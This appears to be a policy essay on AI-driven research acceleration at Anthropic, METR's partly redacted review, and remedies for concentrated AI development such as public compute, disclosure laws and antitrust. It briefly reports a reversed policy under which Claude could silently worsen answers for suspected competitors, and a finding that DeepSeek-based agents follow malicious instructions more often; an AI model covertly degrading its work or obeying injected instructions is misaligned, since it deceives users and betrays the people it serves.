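Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping its competitors, but let METR list what was removed. According to Bot Mutiny, the list includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also let METR publish an analysis based on the scores of unreleased models.

The pattern suggests that Anthropic guards information about what causes its progress more closely than information about how fast it is progressing. A rival can't learn how to catch up from a high score or a loss curve, but it could use an estimate of how much each kind of algorithmic work contributes to decide where to put its researchers. An analysis of bottlenecks could keep it from buying chips when it was short of something else. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, called the details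 commercially sensitive but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The hidden evidence also bears on safety. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The company was less certain in the private version of the same report, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, concludes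 from the November report that Anthropic has since passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Readers can't verify that conclusion without the redacted evidence.

Even METR did not get to examine everything it had planned to. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving capabilities. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions.

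### How much credit belongs to research compute

Tadepalli argues that METR's 80% figure overstates AI's contribution. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training runs, but Anthropic may also have increased the compute it used for experiments. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas worth testing, a lab has good reason to buy more compute to test them.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula. Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive and the lab responds by doubling its research compute. The extra labour multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37, so together they double it. Going by these exponents, labour accounts for 55% of the doubling and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the whole speed-up to AI labour and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for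 other causes.

The argument assumes that each additional chip costs the lab the same as the last. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a post by Tadepalli, gives the author's calculation for rising costs. If compute became more expensive as the lab used more of it, the lab would buy less and AI would deserve more of the credit. But AI's share of the credit would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. Rental prices rose by only about 30% in early 2026, but the true cost could have risen faster, because a lab that takes chips from paying customers may give up more than the rental price.

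A bigger weakness is that Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what a sensible lab would do. Anthropic's total compute has grown quickly, but it was already growing before October 2025. Extra research compute can explain a speed-up only if research compute started growing faster. A few years of Anthropic's figures on compute allocation could show whether it did.

The two estimates also conflict less than they appear to. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic bought the additional compute because AI had made compute more useful, so an estimate of how much slower Anthropic would have been without AI should credit AI for that compute too. But another lab would need both the AI and the chips to achieve the same speed-up, so Tadepalli's division is more useful for judging centralization, even though the exact shares are uncertain.

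### What a rival would need

If AI labour drives most progress, the lab with the best internal model has an advantage that money can't easily replace. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

AI that speeds up research can lengthen or shorten the replication lag, depending on who has access to it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a leader is four months ahead and AI doubles its pace of research, while its rival's pace stays the same. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old rate and the rival 12, so the lead has grown from four months to 16. But if the rival can use a model that is nearly as good, its pace doubles too. The lead is then still four months of progress at the old rate, but the rival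 can cover it in two months.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment on how much a better model speeds up research. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 did as well in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. If that held for all of a lab's research, Greenblatt's formula implies that a lab with the older model would need about twice as much research compute to keep up. It probably doesn't, because METR tested a single task with a clear goal, the kind of work AI does best.

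If research compute matters more, the labs with the most chips will lead even when their rivals have equally good models. Labs also need chips to run the AI researchers. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. A university could subscribe to the same model that a lab's staff use and still be unable to run thousands of copies on its own research problems.

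The two advantages also reinforce each other through sales. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue gives a company more money for compute. A lab with the best model can therefore also end up with the most chips, if customers will pay more for a better model.

### Why the feedback may stay weak

Anthropic expects human review to limit progress if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. Running experiments could limit progress more, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to program may still have to wait weeks for chips. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

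METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Tadepalli explains the finding by saying that Anthropic can avoid a shortage of experiment compute by buying more. If so, the acceleration could continue at Anthropic but stall at a lab that couldn't afford the chips.

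A faster pace at one company can also have causes other than AI systems doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when AI systems did little research. The acceleration began at roughly the time reasoning models arrived, which other labs soon copied. Some of Anthropic's recent speed-up may likewise come from reinforcement learning methods that its competitors already use.

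The public sale of strong models weakens the feedback further. In November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model led Fable 5.2 by about seven points on the company's capability index, a substantial gap similar to the one between OpenAI's o1 and o3. But any customer can use Fable 5.2, and rivals can also use their own models. The leader's advantage in AI labour is therefore the gap between its internal model and the best one its rivals can use, which is much smaller than the gap between having AI help and having none.

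AI-led research rates medium for centralization because the five US labs and four Chinese labs that can run experiments at or near the frontier can also run large numbers of research agents. It rates high for closure because a lab can use an internal model for its own research without revealing the model or the discoveries. The centralization rating would rise to high if the leading labs kept their best models internal and the gap between those models and the ones available to customers widened.

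## Ways to keep a stage open

Governments and funders can open a stage by paying for something outsiders lack or by making labs disclose something they know. Each remedy works only on certain stages, and people disagree about whether some stages should be open.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

People who favour secrecy worry about misuse, theft and racing. A criminal can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights. A hostile government can use a published method without having to steal it. Publication also helps rivals catch up, which gives the leader less time to make its models safe. Oversight may also be easier with few labs, since a government can inspect five companies more easily than fifty. Akimitsu cites Sastry and colleagues (2024), who consider compute unusually easy to govern because officials can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because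 few companies make it.

Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, which can make restricting access seem reasonable, but argues that safety comes from correcting errors. Medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, so a dangerous technology needs more researchers studying it. Konwinski also distrusts labs that act as governors of the field. In mid-2026, critics attacked an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic backed down, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

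The comparison with aviation supports publishing safety findings more than publishing everything, because investigators publish the causes of crashes but aircraft makers keep many of their designs secret. The opposing argument, that a few labs are easier to oversee, holds only if those labs allow outside scrutiny. In 2026 Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence and declined a British safety review.

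The dispute is easier to settle one stage at a time. If a lab publishes how it tested a model for reward hacking, other researchers can find flaws in the method, and a criminal learns almost nothing useful. Tests of weapons knowledge are an exception, because the questions themselves may be dangerous. Publishing weights permanently gives everyone the model's full abilities. That is a serious risk with a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, but a small one with Ai2's 32-billion-parameter model, since anyone can already download stronger models.

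A criminal without thousands of chips can do little with training recipes or large experiments. The main objection to publishing them is that they would help competing labs and governments. Even supporters of secrecy have reason to want disclosure of who has the chips, because oversight depends on that information.

| Remedy | Stages it can open | What outsiders would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing | Chips, experiments | The labs' unpublished results |
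| Public funding of fully open models | Data, experiments, recipes | Models as strong as the leaders' |
| Disclosure laws | Data, evaluation | The data mixture and the recipe |
| Antitrust | Cloud computing, release | Money for frontier research |

### Public computing

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to computing power, data and models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 projects with help from more than 25 private partners. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming permanent.

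The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource is tiny by the standards of a frontier lab. The NSF announced that one partner, Voltage Park, agreed to provide a million hours on H100 chips. That equals 114 chips running for a year, or about three-quarters of the chip time used for Ai2's 32-billion-parameter model. The chips OpenAI devoted to research and training at the end of 2025 could do the same work in about 70 minutes. Other partners also contribute, but the latest public money won't buy chips. Bruch (2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run the resource, and GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* explains that the award covers operations and coordination, not research or infrastructure.

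A small computing resource can still support useful experiments. Barnett found that about half of the pretraining innovations in two leading models would have been possible on eight H100s. At eight chips per team, 114 chips would be enough for 14 teams at a time. But the resource's partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Marciniak argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) that depending on a few providers may steer universities towards research that suits those companies' platforms. Marciniak wants enough public capacity for scientists to test companies' claims without the companies' help.

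Europe is planning on a much larger scale. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, puts the investment in its 19 existing "AI factories" at €2.6 billion. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", for which governments would provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion, according to DW. E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* reports that four smaller sites would each have 25,000 to 75,000 chips and three larger ones 40,000 to 100,000. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives a higher figure, at least 100,000 chips per site.

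All seven sites at full size would have 600,000 chips, according to E&E News's figures. If each chip were worth 2.5 H100s, like Nvidia's B200, the total would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. The sites probably won't open until 2028. Chips will be faster by then, but the labs will also have many more of them. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025.

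The public would also get only part of this capacity. Governments will promise to buy computing time once the sites open, rather than pay to build them, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU will commit at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match its contribution. If each pays 17% and gets computing time in proportion, the public share would be about a third. The EU has committed €1 billion so far, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget.

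The operators have to find other customers for the rest, and the tender allows hyperscalers to be among the first. Open Future points out that these include the companies Europe wants to depend on less. A gigafactory could therefore add to the capacity of companies that already control most of the world's AI chips.

The tender is also running late. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that in October the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids alone is weak evidence of low interest, because bidders have little reason to submit early. In November the deadline for the smaller sites moved again, to 4 February 2027, because some member states had not finished budgeting for their share (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*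 (2026)).

### Public money for open models

Governments can also pay for a model and require its makers to publish everything. Swiss public institutions built Apertus, and Poland's digital ministry has released PLLuM. Most governments can afford the chip time for a single training run. Repeating the pretraining of the K2 Team's flagship model would cost about $3 million at 2025 contract prices.

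The research behind a frontier recipe costs billions of dollars. Konwinski does not expect a publicly funded research commons to match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes a smaller budget will push it towards architectures and safety techniques that the big labs overlook.

A public lab could be most useful by running the kinds of large experiments that companies keep secret and publishing the results, including the failures. Barnett's trends imply that a typical new method will cost $11 million to $14 million a year to develop in 2028, so a funder with $100 million a year could support seven to nine such projects at once. Publishing their results would open part of a stage that is now highly susceptible to closed-sourcing. It might not help small labs catch up, because the companies with the most chips would gain the most from any method that works best at scale.

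### Disclosure laws

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the official six-page template, which covers public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data.

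Few developers complied before the EU could punish them. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. Enforcement began on 2 August, and that week their group, the AI Accountability Lab, counted 39 summaries and 20 missing ones (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). By December, its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, showed 80 summaries and 46 missing ones. The number of summaries had doubled, but more than a third were still missing because companies kept releasing models without them.

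The group grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people such as authors who want to know whether a developer used their work.

| Model | Access | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Fully open | A | A+ |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Open weights | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Closed | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Open weights | D+ | D+ |

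The grades are one group's judgment, but the omissions behind them are easy to check. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers named Common Crawl without saying which version they used, so outsiders could not tell which pages were in the data. Open weights did not guarantee better disclosure. DeepSeek-V4 has the same usefulness grade as the closed models in the table and a lower transparency grade, and the group could not find a summary for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

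Even a perfect summary would not let a rival rebuild the corpus, because the Act calls for broad rather than technically detailed summaries and the template allows for trade secrets. Better enforcement would therefore help authors defend their rights but do little to make the data mixture public.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, deals with later stages. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Anthropic's risk reports contain this kind of information. METR found a weak argument in one of them, but only after seeing unpublished evidence, so published reports can't replace access to that evidence. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, so the law may not cover some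 of the strongest models.

### Antitrust

Competition authorities can block mergers and challenge exclusive deals between cloud companies and labs. Akimitsu notes that American enforcers have begun to examine such partnerships.

Breaking up a lab could change a stage's rating. If OpenAI had split in two at the end of 2025, each half would have had about 870,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI. Six labs instead of five would have operated at that scale, enough to lower the centralization of compute from high to medium. But a university would have been no closer to training a frontier model, and each half would have had to pay for its own experiments. Marciniak therefore considers competition enforcement necessary but insufficient, and adds that models from different companies may still depend on the same cloud or chip supplier.

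Antitrust is weakest against chipmaking bottlenecks, because most of the companies and refineries involved are outside American jurisdiction. Governments have to use export controls or industrial policy instead, and export controls only restrict supply further.

Industrial policy is more promising for minerals than for lithography. Akimitsu finds that most of the concentration in minerals comes from where companies built refineries, not from where the ore is. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of its cobalt. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina, which is made from bauxite (aluminium ore), but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times the current supply of gallium if plants added recovery equipment.

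### Open weights without public compute

A remedy can fail because a government adopts it without other remedies. Lovén argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) that open weights are supposed to let the public inspect a model, but without public compute, control returns to whoever owns the chips.

Suppose a government persuades every frontier lab to publish its weights, and each model is the size of Kimi K3. A university can download one for free, but needs 35 H100s just to hold it in memory. To investigate what causes a dangerous behaviour, its researchers may want to retrain the whole model. By a common rule of thumb, that takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips have to store gradients and other records as well as the weights. The university would then need at least 560 H100s, which cost $6.4 million to $7.8 million a year. Researchers could answer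 some questions, but not all, with cheaper methods that adjust only a small part of the model.

The university will probably have to rent those chips from a hyperscaler, which may have a competing model. If prices rise by 30%, as they did in early 2026, or a lab reserves the chips first, the investigation stops. The NAIRR could not easily supply the chips instead. Voltage Park's million chip-hours would run three copies of K3 for a year, leaving none for retraining.

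The reverse policy can fail too. If a public computing centre offers only closed models, its managers decide who can use them, and the labs still decide what users can see. Lovén thinks that adopting only one of these remedies can be worse than adopting neither, because companies adapt to the rule that exists and exploit the absence of the other. The argument is theoretical, and K3 is a partial counterexample, since its customers can switch between hosting companies even though no government supplies the chips. Having only one remedy is a more serious problem for researchers and auditors, who need to do more than use the model.

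Lovén proposes tying the remedies together, for example by making open weights a condition of access to public computing. European governments could do this with the computing time they buy from the gigafactories, by reserving some of it for people who study open models and publish their findings.

### Limits on Chinese models

Some proposals would make AI research less open. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) compared Chinese open-weight models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it. To avoid repeating this, the committees' Republican chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *US companies' use of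 Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, as the focus of the committees' investigation.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This security risk is a good reason to keep such an agent out of a power station's control system, but not to stop researchers from studying the weights. The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect, because a company can often replace a model by changing its software, though this is harder if the company has built its own model on top of it.

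Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to build Composer 2, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Many other developers also start from Chinese weights. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. A narrow ban on using Chinese models in sensitive infrastructure would not affect most of this work. A general ban would take away the weights that let American companies without a frontier lab's budget do competitive post-training.

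The House committees found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance, and they also recommend building one. If restrictions come before one exists, many American developers will have to use closed models in the meantime. A bill that advanced in Congress in September avoids this problem by promoting American open models and publicizing the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

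China could also end its supply of open weights. Outlook India reports that Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to its leading models. Copies already downloaded would keep working, but developers outside China would have no newer Chinese weights to build on, and the old ones would fall further behind the frontier.
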